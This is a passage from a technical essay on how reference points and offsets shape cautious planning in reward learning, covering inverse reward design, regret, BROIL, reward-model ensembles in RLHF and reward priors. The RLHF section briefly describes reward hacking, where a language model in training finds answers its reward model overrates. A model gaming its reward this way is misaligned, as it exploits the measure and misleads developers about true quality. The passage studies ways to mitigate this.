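where the integral adds up a term for every trajectory the robot could take. It comes from applying the first section's model of an expert who sometimes makes mistakes to whole trajectories. Subtracting it turns a trajectory's reward into the logarithm of the probability that such a person would take it. The robot then looks for a trajectory that this person would be reasonably likely to choose whichever candidate is true. In the three-option example, the person takes the new route 67% of the time under hypothesis 1 and 24% under hypothesis 2. The known route and staying put each drop to 9% under one of the hypotheses, so the robot takes the new route.

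Here the comparison is with everything the robot could do rather than with a single default plan, so the number of available trajectories matters as well as their quality. Suppose the known route is a road with six equally good lanes, and the planner counts each lane as a separate trajectory. The extra lanes raise the constant more under hypothesis 2, where the road is good. The new route's lowest probability falls to 5.7%, while each lane has at least 6.2%, so the robot goes back to the known route even though the hypotheses and the value of each route are unchanged.

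Before their main tests, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried every combination of formula and offset in two versions of their grid world, one with unexpected lava and one where two sensors that used to agree no longer did. They report in the appendix that the choice of formula had the largest effect, and that the per-step version was substantially more robust. They suspect this is because the per-step formula can take its pessimism about lava from one sample and its pessimism about grass from another, whereas the per-trajectory formula needs a single sample that is pessimistic about every terrain.

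The choice of offset also made a substantial difference, and the training features did best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute this to the similarity of the training and test maps, which meant the robot could usually find a trajectory much like those available in training, even with lava on the map. They expect the right choice to be "situational". This caveat is important because the experiment was meant to find the best planner for the main tests and used the same kind of world as those tests. It is good evidence that the offset matters, but only weak evidence about which offset would work best elsewhere.

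Whichever offset the designer picks, the robot leaves the default only if doing so scores better under nearly all of its candidate reward functions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their robot therefore avoids unfamiliar good things as well as unfamiliar bad ones, and would steer clear of a giant pot of gold. They hope that it will eventually use its posterior to ask the designer questions.

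### Why evidence about choices leaves the zero open

Proposition 1 in *Inverse Reward Design* shows that no amount of the evidence the method uses can settle where zero lies. The method assumes that a designer is more likely to write a proxy reward if the behaviour it produces in training scores well under the true weights w. This likelihood is a fraction. Adding φ₀ to all the features multiplies the numerator by exp(β w · φ₀), where β stands for how good the designer is at writing rewards. The denominator sums the same expression over every proxy reward the designer could have written, so it gains the same factor, and the two cancel. The posterior over weights is therefore unchanged. Worst-case planning does depend on the zero, so the planner must get it from somewhere else.

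The same holds for most evidence about what people choose. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out what a learner could infer from unlimited data of various kinds. One transformation of the reward that often escapes detection is *potential shaping*, which adds

γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

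to the reward for each step, where γ is the discount factor and Φ is any function of the state. Along a trajectory, each state's potential enters once with a plus and once with a minus, and everything cancels except −Φ(starting state). Every trajectory from the same start therefore gains or loses the same total. Even complete knowledge of how a noisily rational expert behaves cannot distinguish a reward function from its shaped versions. Unlimited noisy comparisons between whole trajectories also leave a constant free.

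Skalse and colleagues prove one important exception. If people can compare fragments of any length, including an empty fragment with no steps, their choices determine the reward of every possible step. The empty fragment has a total reward of exactly 0, so it supplies the missing zero. In the standard model of noisy choice, with the person's reliability set to 1, someone who prefers a fragment to the empty one 73% of the time values it at 1 point. But it is odd to ask whether ten seconds of a robot sweeping the floor is better than no time at all, and a person who answers has supplied a reference point. Numerical ratings of whole trajectories would also fix the level, provided a rating of zero means the same thing whatever the person wants.

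A recent result states precisely what choices reveal and what they leave out. van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, study a decision maker whose actions are visible and whose rewards are not. They assume the same model of noisy choice. They then take the logarithm of each action's probability and treat it as though it were the reward. For any policy,

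value under the log-probabilities = value under the true reward − average soft value of the starting state

The *soft value* is the value of the decision maker's noisily optimal behaviour, including a bonus for randomness. It doesn't depend on which policy is being evaluated, so it cancels when one policy's value is subtracted from another's. Behaviour therefore identifies every such difference but not the level of the values. Van der Laan and colleagues add the condition that the new policies face the same dynamics and discount factor as the observed behaviour. If either changes, behaviour may not identify even the differences.

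For a single choice, the soft value is the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, as is the third offset in inverse reward design. In the three-option example, a person under hypothesis 1 would take the new route 67% of the time, take the known route 9% of the time and stay put 24% of the time. The logarithms of these probabilities are −0.41, −2.41 and −1.41. The new route still leads the known route by 2 points and staying put by 1 point, but the original values of 5, 3 and 4 are not recovered. An agent that used these log-probabilities as rewards would be using the third offset, whether or not its designer had meant to choose an offset.

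Van der Laan and colleagues recover the reward itself by fixing the average reward of a reference way of acting in each state. They prove that only one reward function then fits the behaviour. Economists often impose this kind of normalisation by giving a reference action, such as an outside option, an immediate reward of zero. Knowledge of the subject may justify the normalisation, and separate data on rewards could supply the fixed value, but the observed choices cannot do either.

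The choice of zero can affect the robot's plan only where the surviving hypotheses disagree about the differences in reward between plans. If the evidence pinned down every difference, the hypotheses would all rank the plans alike, by the same margins, and no offset could change the robot's choice. A cautious planner is meant for cases where they still disagree, such as lava that never appeared in training. A strict Bayesian could reply that the reward prior already gives each candidate a level as well as a set of differences. But choices never update the level, so a worst-case planner that relies on it is acting on a part of the prior that evidence from choices cannot correct.

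### Variance penalties and tail risk

Worst-case planning is an extreme form of caution, and milder forms might be expected to avoid the problem. But an offset also affects the variance penalty from the first section, because

variance of [V − c] = variance of V + variance of c − 2 × covariance of V and c

where V is the plan's value under each candidate and c is the offset. The variance of c is the same for every plan, but the covariance is not. Take the three options again, with equal probabilities and a multiple of 1. Without an offset, the new route scores 3 − 4 = −1 and the known route 2.5 − 0.25 = 2.25, so the robot takes the known route. With staying put at zero, the new route is worth 1 under both hypotheses and has no variance, so it scores 1. The known route scores 0.5 − 2.25 = −1.75, and the robot switches to the new route.

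*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) describes a robot that refines its posterior by asking people which reward functions work best in batches of environments, while planning with either the per-step minimum or a variance penalty. The paper mentions comparison with baseline features as an option in inverse reward design, but both of its own planning rules start from the plain product of weights and features. A square whose features are all zero therefore has the same reward under every set of weights, and the planner treats that reward as certain. This means that the choice of what a zero represents in the feature list also determines which squares look safe.

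Tail-risk measures average over the worst part of the distribution, such as the worst tenth in Bajgar and colleagues' grid worlds. They need an offset because it helps determine which candidates fall in the tail for a given plan. The offset matters less as the tail grows. In the three-option example, a robot that averages over the worst 60% of the distribution takes the known route without an offset (2.17 points against 1.67) and the new route when staying put scores zero (1 against −0.5). If it averages over the worst 80%, it takes the new route under any offset. At 100% the measure is expected reward, so the offset always cancels. A designer who tests only a mildly cautious agent could therefore miss a reference point that would affect a more cautious agent's choices.

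The reference point can also be the bottom of a scale. *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (Ellis, Wigness and colleagues, 2021) gives a ground robot a fixed list of possible weights for each type of terrain. If the demonstrations leave a terrain's weight uncertain enough, the robot uses the lowest weight on the list. Otherwise it uses the average. In simulation, the robot avoided the dangerous terrain entirely in two of three test scenarios and spent less time on it than rival methods in all three. The rule treats unknown ground as if it were the worst ground the designer allowed for. Extending the list downwards can therefore send the robot on a longer detour around the same puddle, even without new evidence about puddles.

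### Regret and the options it counts

Regret looks like a way out. For each candidate reward function, it measures how far a plan falls short of the best plan for that candidate:

regret of a plan under w = value of the best plan under w − value of the plan under w

A constant added under w raises both terms and cancels, so the designer doesn't have to supply an offset. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) uses this measure when the reward is only partly specified, in a game where the decision maker picks a policy and an adversary picks the reward function that maximizes the loss. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) applies the same definition to finite sets of decision problems that may differ in their rewards, dynamics or starting states. In alignment research, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*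 (2025) uses it to choose the policy with the lowest expected regret against an adversary who chooses the mix of training levels.

Regret solves the problem of arbitrary zeros in the features, but it still has a reference point, the best plan under each hypothesis, which depends on which plans count as available. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2013) gives the example of a robot that falls downstairs while delivering 1,000 cupcakes. It has broken either one cupcake, which the client will tolerate, or ten, which the client won't. Carrying on is worth 10,000 in the good case and −10,000 in the bad one. Going back for new cupcakes is worth 0 in both. Checking the box first lowers the value by 4,999, to 5,001 in the good case and −4,999 in the bad one. The largest regrets are 10,000 for carrying on, 10,000 for going back and 4,999 for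 checking, so a robot that minimizes its largest regret checks the box.

Halpern and Leung then add a fourth option worth 20,000 in the good case and −20,000 in the bad one. Because the best result in the good case is now 20,000, the largest regret rises to 14,999 for checking and 20,000 for going back, but stays at 10,000 for carrying on. Adding the fourth option therefore makes the robot carry on without checking, even though it doesn't take that option. Similarly, in the three-option example, adding a shortcut worth 0 under hypothesis 1 and 4 under hypothesis 2 would make a robot that minimises its largest regret return to the known route.

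*Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) notes that economists have long known of this dependence. It also explains why the theorem of d'Aspremont and Gevers does not apply to regret. Under that theorem, a planner whose ranking is unaffected by separate shifts in the zero points of the utilities has to add the utilities up. The theorem requires the ranking of two options to depend only on those two options, and regret violates this condition. An agent with a single probability distribution can avoid the dependence by minimising its expected regret, but Halpern and Leung point out that this ranks options exactly as expected utility does, so the extra caution disappears as well.

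Measuring from the best plan is itself a choice. *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* (Puppe and Schlag, 2006) also discusses *maximin joy*, which measures from the worst available result under each hypothesis. With the original three options, the regret and joy rules both lead to the new route. If we add a useless option, such as circling the house, worth 1 point under either hypothesis, the regret rule still leads to the new route because circling is never the best option. But circling is the worst option under hypothesis 1, and adding it changes the joy rule's result to the known route.

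Puppe and Schlag also show that regret needs more than differences within each hypothesis. They build on Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951), an axiomatic study of rules for choosing without probabilities. Their axioms single out minimax regret only if the ranges of possible payoffs in different states of the world overlap. If every payoff in some states is lower than every payoff in the others, a rule can ignore either the good states or the bad ones and still satisfy the axioms. In their words, "points of comparison are missing". An agent that is unsure of the reward has the same difficulty with units. If all the values under hypothesis 2 are multiplied by 3, the new route's largest regret becomes 3 while the known route's is still 2, so the robot takes the known route. Expected reward is also sensitive to units, so this is no reason to prefer it to regret. But although regret doesn't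 require a common zero point across hypotheses, it still requires a common unit.

Despite all this, regret's reference point has a real advantage over an offset. It depends on which plans a robot can carry out, which is largely a fact about the robot and its surroundings that a designer can check, whereas the zero of a reward scale is a convention. But which plans to compare against is still partly a modelling choice, especially for an agent that acts over time and gives up some plans as it goes. Halpern and Leung (2015), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, ask whether plans that are no longer possible should still count towards regret.

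Their example is a student with an exam in two days, which may be easy or hard. Suppose, consistent with their conditions, that each day of play is worth 2 points and that, if the exam is hard, studying on both days earns 5 points and never studying loses 3. Studying on both days then scores 0 if the exam is easy and 5 if it is hard. Playing and then studying scores 2 in either case, and playing on both days scores 4 if the exam is easy and 1 if it is hard. The largest regrets for these plans are 4, 3 and 4, respectively. The student chooses the plan with the smallest of these, so they play on the first day and intend to study on the second.

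On the second day, studying on both days is no longer possible. If the student drops that option from the menu, studying now has a largest regret of 2 and playing has 1, so the student plays again. If the option stays on the menu as a standard of comparison, studying has a largest regret of 3 and playing has 4, so the student studies as planned. The designer of a regret-minimising robot must also decide whether to keep lost options on the menu, which is similar to choosing between a baseline fixed at the start and one that moves with each step. Halpern and Leung prove that keeping the original menu prevents such reversals as long as the agent learns nothing new. If the agent does learn, keeping the menu is still necessary, but its beliefs must also meet further conditions for it to stick to its plan.

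## The view that the reference point should be named openly

A worst-case planner needs a zero point for reward, and evidence about people's choices can't supply one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues let the designer pick an offset. Other researchers write the comparison into the objective, so that the agent compares every policy's reward with that of a *reference policy*, a named way of behaving such as a demonstrator's. The argument for this is that a cautious agent will have a reference point anyway, and people can only check the ones they know about.

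### A demonstrator as the reference

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, study an agent that has watched a person do a task and inferred a posterior over that person's possible reward functions. They wanted a middle course between maximising expected reward, which ignores rare disasters, and worst-case planning, which might keep a driverless car from ever merging onto a busy highway. Their method, called BROIL, maximises

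m × (expected score) + (1 − m) × (average score over the worst tail)

where m lies between 0 and 1, and the tail is the worst few per cent of reward functions for the policy in question. The score can simply be the policy's total reward. In the other version, which Brown and colleagues call baseline regret, it is

score under w = reward of the policy under w − reward of the demonstrator under w

Baseline regret compares a plan with what the demonstrator did, rather than with the best plan available, as regret in the earlier sense does. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the designer needs only the average features in the recorded demonstrations, not a complete description of the demonstrator's policy. The demonstrator's reward shifts every plan's expected score by the same amount, so it can affect the agent's choice only through the tail. At m = 1 the two versions produce the same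 policy.

Brown and colleagues first tried the version without a demonstrator, on a factory whose machines age through four stages. Replacing parts has a fairly predictable cost, while doing nothing costs little on average but carries a risk of a very large cost that grows as a machine ages. With 2,000 sampled reward functions and a tail of 1%, the agent with m = 1 never replaced anything. At m = 0 it always replaced parts in the oldest machines and sometimes in machines at the two preceding stages. Intermediate values of m lowered expected reward slightly and improved the tail greatly. The agent could do without a reference policy here because a cost of zero means the same thing under every hypothesis.

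The other experiment used a grid of white and red squares with unknown costs and an exit in one corner. The demonstrator walked to the exit over white squares only. The agent also had to plan from squares where it had seen no demonstration, and the shortest path from those squares crossed red. With m = 0 and a tail of 5%, the version without a reference took a shortcut through a red square, while the version that subtracted the demonstrator's reward avoided red altogether. As m rose, the subtracting version also began to take shortcuts.

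This can happen in a simple example with invented numbers. Suppose the shortcut crosses one red square and one white, and the long way crosses four white squares. Under hypothesis 1, crossing a white square scores −3 and crossing a red one scores −4. Under hypothesis 2, white scores −1 and red scores −7. The shortcut then scores −7 under hypothesis 1 and −8 under hypothesis 2, while the long way scores −12 and −4, so a worst-case planner takes the shortcut. Now suppose the demonstrator, who started elsewhere, also crossed four white squares and so also scored −12 and −4. After the planner subtracts these values, the shortcut scores 5 and −4 and the long way scores 0 under both hypotheses, so the planner takes the long way.

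Both versions of BROIL did clearly better than two older methods, one of which was a worst-case planner that also measured performance against the demonstrator. But Brown and colleagues scored all the policies on the posterior, without assuming a true reward function. The comparison therefore shows that BROIL does well on its own objective, but not whether the demonstrator would have wanted the shortcut or the detour. Brown and colleagues suggest that subtracting a baseline policy's reward is more appropriate when a good baseline is available.

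### Why comparisons leave a constant for each prompt

Developers of language models often learn a reward from comparisons. A person reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better answer, and the developers fit a *reward model* that scores answers so as to predict such choices. The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which applies the earlier model of noisy choice to a pair of answers:

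P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

As in inverse reward design, a constant c added to both scores cancels, because it multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(c). Only the difference between the scores affects the probability, as the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. Because people compare answers to the same prompt, each prompt can have its own constant. According to *Poolwise* (2026), such shifts don't change the training loss, the accuracy on pairs, or the ranking of answers within a prompt.

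The choice of reference point rarely matters with a single reward model. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that adding a separate constant to each prompt's rewards leaves the best policy unchanged under both of the training objectives it studies. But the choice does matter when comparing prompts. The paper adds that, without common anchors, a low average reward can't show that a prompt is difficult.

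The constants also matter for caution. A language model in training can find answers that its reward model overrates, which is called reward hacking. One remedy is to train an *ensemble* of reward models and use the lowest score any of them gives, which *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) calls worst-case optimisation. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) explains that training is then safe as long as at least one member does not overestimate the true reward. But whether a score is an overestimate depends on where zero lies.

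Suppose two reward models score the answers to two prompts, and each prompt has a stock answer, such as "I don't know."

| Prompt and answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Lowest score | Lowest lead over the stock answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, answer A | 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prompt 1, answer B | 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Prompt 1, stock answer | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prompt 2, answer C | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Prompt 2, answer D | 2 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
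| Prompt 2, stock answer | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Taking the lowest raw score for each answer favours B on prompt 1 and D on prompt 2. These lowest scores all come from model 2 on prompt 1 and from model 1 on prompt 2, because those models happen to have the lower constants there. The other model has no influence, even though it puts A or C ahead by 3 points. Subtracting each model's overall average wouldn't help, since both averages are 3.5. Subtracting each model's score for the stock answer removes the constants, and the minimum then favours A and C, which beat the stock answer by at least 1 point in both models. This result still depends on choosing the stock answer as the reference. If B were the reference for prompt 1, A would score 3 and −1, B would score 0 in both models, and the ensemble would favour B.

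Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, call the minimum and the median "meaningless" when the reward models' scores are offset by different constants. They add a small penalty during training that pushes the two scores in each compared pair to sum to zero, which in effect makes the pair's midpoint the reference point. This makes the minimum meaningful, but in their experiments the minimum still did worse overall than the mean, the median or the mean minus the standard deviation. A common zero also doesn't help when all the models make the same mistake, and the researchers still found reward hacking where every member of the ensemble overrated the same kind of answer.

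Ratings can supply the zero, because a reward model that has to reproduce a score of 7 out of 10 can't add a constant to all its scores. The people who give the ratings then set the reference point, and they need to mean the same thing by 7 on every prompt. Ratings lose this advantage if the training uses only the differences between them. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, observe that a comparison can't show whether both answers are good or both are poor. They add the difference between the two ratings to the training data, which improved the resulting language models. This difference shows how much better one answer is, but it would be the same if a constant were added to both ratings, so it doesn't set the zero.

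### Subtracting the value of a reference policy

Theorists of preference learning met the same problem when they tried to prove that caution helps. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023), the reward is a weighted sum of features. The agent considers every set of weights close to the one that best fits the comparisons, and picks the policy with the highest worst-case value across those sets. The paper gives a case with four actions in which an agent that uses only the best-fitting weights has an expected loss of at least 0.1, however many comparisons it sees. The cautious agent's loss shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons.

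Zhu and colleagues subtract a reference vector v from the features before taking the worst case. In their illustration, one action has features (1, 1) and the other has (1, 0). Comparing the two can reveal the weight of the second feature but not the first, which both actions share. The first action's total score is therefore as uncertain as the untested weight, and the agent's estimate of it can become arbitrarily pessimistic. Subtracting v = (1, 0) removes the shared feature and leaves only the one that people's choices have tested.

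Zhu and colleagues remark that subtracting the reference vector v does not change the induced policy. This is true for any one set of weights, but v also determines how much their formula subtracts from each action's score for uncertainty. Suppose the first of two actions has an estimated reward 1 point higher than the second, and the margin of error on that difference is 2. If the second action is the reference, the first scores 1 − 2 = −1 and the second scores 0, so the agent takes the second. If the first is the reference, it scores 0 and the second scores −1 − 2 = −3, so the agent takes the first. As a rule of thumb, Zhu and colleagues recommend using the most common feature vector in the data as v.

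Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extend the method to rewards of any form. Their agent chooses

the policy that maximises min over r of [value of the policy under r − value of the reference under r]

where r ranges over the reward functions that fit the comparisons almost as well as the best one. They explain that comparisons limit the uncertainty about the difference between two trajectories, but not about the reward of a single trajectory.

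The subtraction also guarantees a minimum score. The reference policy scores exactly 0 under every reward function the agent considers, because the agent subtracts that policy's value from the same value. The policy with the highest worst-case score must therefore score at least 0 under all of them. This means it does at least as well as the reference if the true reward function is among them, which Zhan and colleagues show is very likely under their assumptions. They recommend using the behaviour recorded in the data as the reference, so that the agent does no worse than that behaviour.

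A planner with a hidden zero offers no such assurance. In the three-option example from the previous section, the planner without an offset took the known route. If hypothesis 1 is true, that route leaves people 1 point worse off than if the robot had stayed put. When staying put was the named reference, the planner took the new route, which leaves people 1 point better off than staying put under either hypothesis.

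Recent methods for language models still subtract a reference policy's score. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) adjust a reward model so that it predicts people's comparisons well while giving the policy that exploits it as small a lead as possible over a fixed reference policy, usually one that imitates the answers in the dataset. If they used the raw score instead, the reward model could lower every score by a million points and still predict comparisons equally well. It would look very pessimistic but be no more cautious about particular answers. On a summarisation task where the system picked the highest-scoring of several drafts, the method raised the share of summaries that beat a human-written one from 32.0% to 39.2%.

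Standard training also uses a reference policy to penalise the language model for moving away from the model it started as. Viano and colleagues describe this penalty as a guardrail. The starting model is a baseline much like those in the first section, except that the penalty measures change in behaviour instead of change in the world. Xu and colleagues removed the penalty but kept the reference policy in the reward model's objective. The resulting model moved far from the dataset's answers and generally did as well as established methods or better. In their tests, an agent with a carefully built reward could do without the baseline, but building that reward still required a reference policy.

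Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, apply the idea to an ensemble. They train several copies of a language model on separate parts of the comparison data, and treat how much an answer's probability has risen under each copy since the start of training as that copy's reward for the answer. Before taking the minimum across copies, they subtract from each copy's reward its average reward for answers to the same prompt elsewhere in the data, so the reference point is the average answer in the dataset.

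Barla and colleagues introduce this zero by assuming, "without loss of generality", that the true reward of the data's answers averages zero for each prompt. The assumption is harmless for the true reward, but the minimum over the copies depends on it, so it also helps determine which answers the ensemble treats as safe. The paper doesn't present it as a choice of reference point, so a reader could easily take it for a technicality.

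### Reference values for judging an agent

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophic performance in order to judge agents, not to guide them. They began with two familiar standards. *Best-case value* is what the best possible policy would achieve, the standard that regret uses. But an agent can fall short of this and still do people good. *Worst-case value* is what a capable and malicious agent would achieve, but the usual worry about AI is that an agent causes harm while pursuing something else.

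They therefore measure from the *baseline value*, which is what the world would yield with no agent, down to a second value that is typically much lower. This *orthogonal value* is what people would get from a course of events that has nothing to do with their preferences. Formally, it is the expected value of a trajectory that is independent of the true reward function and has the simplest possible distribution, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can describe. For any η (eta) between 0 and 1, performance V is *η-catastrophic* if

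V ≤ η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value

The threshold is the baseline value at η = 0 and the orthogonal value at η = 1. Between 0 and 1, η measures how much the agent has undone of what people had or would have gained.

Marklund and colleagues calculate the baseline and orthogonal values for a grid of 48 by 48 squares. One random square is the best place to be and another is the worst, and the reward depends on the distance to each. The world probably starts near the best square, because people have already been improving it. Without an agent, it moves one square closer to the best square on most steps. The favourable start contributes about 4.1 to the baseline value and the later improvement about 3.7, or about 7.8 in total. The orthogonal value is 0, since a trajectory unrelated to the two squares is as likely to pass near one as near the other. An agent whose performance is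 3 has lost just over 60% of the difference between the two values.

They use the computer game Minecraft, in which a player might spend years building a city, to show why such a drop should be called "catastrophic". A very short program can describe a world of random blocks or empty air, but not one with parks and fine buildings. The orthogonal value is therefore roughly the value of having no city. That is far worse than the baseline but better than the worst case, which might be a city of giant spiders if the designer has a phobia of them.

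Marklund and colleagues contrast their baseline with the baselines used in side-effects research, which constrain an agent's behaviour. The probabilities in their definition represent the designer's uncertainty, not the agent's, because the agent's prior is part of the design being evaluated. Adding a constant to any of the reward functions shifts the agent's performance and both reference values equally, so it can't change the verdict. Even where the baseline value would cancel out of an agent's objective, people need it to judge whether the agent has done harm.

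### When the named reference is a bad one

A demonstrator may be careless. In the example with red and white squares, suppose the demonstrator had crossed two red squares by mistake, scoring −8 under hypothesis 1 and −14 under hypothesis 2, and that the agent's posterior is unchanged. After the subtraction, the shortcut scores 1 and 6, and the long way scores −4 and 10. The worst-case planner now crosses red. The demonstrator did so badly under hypothesis 2 that both routes score well there, so the planner ignores that hypothesis, even though it is the one under which the shortcut is worse. BROIL uses demonstrations both as evidence about the reward and as the reference. It allows for the demonstrator's mistakes when it infers the reward, but not when it subtracts the demonstrator's score.

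Inaction can be a worse reference point. Suppose a pipe is leaking and the robot can shut off the water. If the household cares about its floor, shutting off the water is worth 0 points and doing nothing is worth −100. If it cares only about having running water, shutting it off is worth −2 and doing nothing is worth 0. A worst-case planner without an offset shuts off the water, because the worst case is then −2 instead of −100. With inaction as the reference, shutting it off scores 100 and −2 while doing nothing scores 0 in both cases, so the robot does nothing and the house floods. Zhan and colleagues' guarantee holds here, but only because the robot's choice is the reference itself. BROIL's mixture reduces the problem. If the two hypotheses are equally likely, the robot shuts off the water once m exceeds about 0.04.

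References for evaluation have similar weaknesses. Marklund and colleagues note that their definition is meaningful only if the baseline value exceeds the orthogonal value, a condition that would fail in a contrived world where people's own activity made things worse. They also discuss a definition of reward hacking by Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, under which an agent does badly if it earns less true reward than a reference policy the designer chooses. If that policy is very good, an agent can earn less than it does and still be helpful.

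The reply to all these cases is that a hidden zero may be just as bad as a stated reference, but a stated reference can be inspected and changed. Once the designer has named the reference, anyone can apply the first section's test and rerun the planner with a different one. If the plan changes, as it does in the leak example, the designer knows what to ask the household.

This is a good reason to prefer a named reference to a hidden one, but it holds only if somebody can recognise a bad reference. The designer has to know something about the reward that the agent doesn't to tell that a demonstrator was careless. An average over a dataset may be harder still to assess. Barla and colleagues mention UltraFeedback, a widely used set of comparisons whose answers come from a pool of language models, some of them proprietary. A developer can name the average of those answers as the reference without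 knowing how good it is.

Since the agent can only guarantee that it will do no worse than its reference policy, the designer should pick one whose results people would accept. If a pipe is leaking, doing nothing does not meet that standard, but phoning the owner probably would.

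## The reward prior and the hypothesis space

A reference policy specifies what an agent compares its plans with. The designer must also choose which reward functions the agent uses for the comparison (the hypothesis space) and how probable each one is before the agent has any evidence (the reward prior). These choices matter most for features that the evidence has no bearing on. In the grid world of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the designer considers only grass and dirt when writing the proxy reward, so the robot has learned nothing about lava when it first encounters some, but it must still decide whether crossing the lava is too risky.

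### When the posterior equals the prior

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, with one weight for grass and another for lava, and the robot's evidence is equally probable whatever the lava weight is. By Bayes' rule,

P(lava weight | evidence) = Σ P(lava weight | grass weight) × P(grass weight | evidence)

where the sum runs over the possible grass weights and P(lava weight | grass weight) comes from the prior. If the prior treats the two weights as independent, this factor equals P(lava weight) for every grass weight. The probabilities of the grass weights add up to 1, which leaves

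P(lava weight | evidence) = P(lava weight)

Studying a thousand more maps of grass and dirt would not change the beliefs about lava that the designer gave the robot.

In an invented example, a robot saves 2 points by crossing one lava square instead of going round. The lava weight has a bell-curve prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If going round is the reference, going round scores 0 under every candidate reward function, and crossing scores 2 plus the lava weight. An agent that maximises expected reward gives crossing a score of 2 and crosses.

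The worst-case planner in inverse reward design considers only a sample of reward functions, so its choice depends on the sample size. The lowest of 10 draws from this bell curve averages about −1.54, which gives crossing a score of about 0.46, so a typical planner crosses. The lowest of 100 draws averages about −2.51, which gives crossing a score of about −0.51, so a typical planner goes round. Individual samples vary, so about 21% of planners with 10 draws would refuse to cross, compared with about 90% of those with 100.

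The table gives the average score for crossing under other priors. The robot crosses if the score is positive.

| Prior for the lava weight | Expected reward | Worst of 10 samples | Worst of 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 2 | 0.46 | −0.51 |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 0.5 | 2 | 1.23 | 0.75 |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 2 | 2 | −1.08 | −3.02 |
| Mean 1, standard deviation 1 | 3 | 1.46 | 0.49 |
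| Mean −3, standard deviation 1 | −1 | −2.54 | −3.51 |

With a prior mean of −3, even the agent that maximises expected reward does not cross. The agent multiplies the prior mean by the amount of lava in a plan, and some plans contain more lava than others, so the prior mean does not cancel as an offset would.

Sampling also hides the fact that a bell curve has no lowest value. A worst-case planner that considered every possible lava weight would never cross lava, however many points crossing saved. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, describe a similar problem with planning against the worst of all the reward functions that could explain an expert's behaviour. This set is unbounded, so every policy has an infinite worst-case loss until a designer restricts the set. A worst-case planner therefore needs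 a limit on how bad lava could be, which the designer can set directly or leave to the number of samples.

The prior mean is a reference point by the first section's test. Moving it from 0 to −3 changes the robot's caution while the map and people's wishes stay the same, and it is the value the robot starts from when it knows nothing about a feature. The number of samples is more like λ, since it sets how heavily the robot weighs its doubts. The standard deviation does the same, except that if it and the mean were both 0, lava would not count as a change. The prior mean is an assumption rather than a convention like the zero of a reward scale, because anyone could check it by asking people what they think of lava, but the robot can't correct it using the evidence it already has.

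### Priors that link features

A prior may instead treat the weights as related. Suppose the designer believes that people who dislike one kind of rough ground tend to dislike others, and gives the grass and lava weights a correlation of 0.8. If the evidence shows that the grass weight is −2, the robot's belief about the lava weight then has a mean of −1.6 and a standard deviation of 0.6. The expected reward of crossing falls to 0.4, and the average score with 10 samples falls from 0.46 to about −0.52, so a typical worst-case planner now goes round. If the grass weight had been +2, the average score for crossing would have been about 2.1 even with 100 samples. In both cases the robot has never seen lava, and no amount of evidence about grass could show whether 0.8 was the right correlation.

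Designers sometimes link features unintentionally. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, study a robot arm that learns first from a person's demonstrations and then from the person's choices between pairs of movements. They require the squares of all the reward weights to add up to at most 1. A large grass weight, positive or negative, therefore limits how large the lava weight can be. If these are the only two features, a robot that has learned a grass weight of −0.9 can consider only lava weights between about −0.44 and 0.44, which limits how much it can believe people dislike lava.

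This limit affected the simulations in which the robot told the person which feature to attend to and the person ignored the others. As the person answered, the robot's weight on that feature grew, and the limit forced down the weights on features it had already learned correctly. When the person had originally neglected only one feature, performance peaked after a few questions and then declined.

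For worlds with continuous states, Bajgar and colleagues use a Gaussian process, a standard prior under which similar states tend to have similar rewards. Evidence about one state therefore affects the robot's beliefs about similar states, so its beliefs about unfamiliar states depend on what the designer counts as similar. In these worlds, their method trains a neural network to stay close to the prior only at the states in the training data, so they recommend adding states that the expert did not visit. Without these, the robot's uncertainty about unfamiliar states depends on how the network happens to extrapolate.

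### Where to centre the prior

The prior mean is usually zero, but it can also be the reward function that the designer wrote down. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) compares the two choices in an appendix. Its robot infers a person's preferences from the state in which it finds a room, and it also has a specified reward for its own task. One method uses a Gaussian prior centred at zero to infer the person's reward, then adds the specified reward to the result. The other centres the prior on the specified reward and uses the inferred reward directly.

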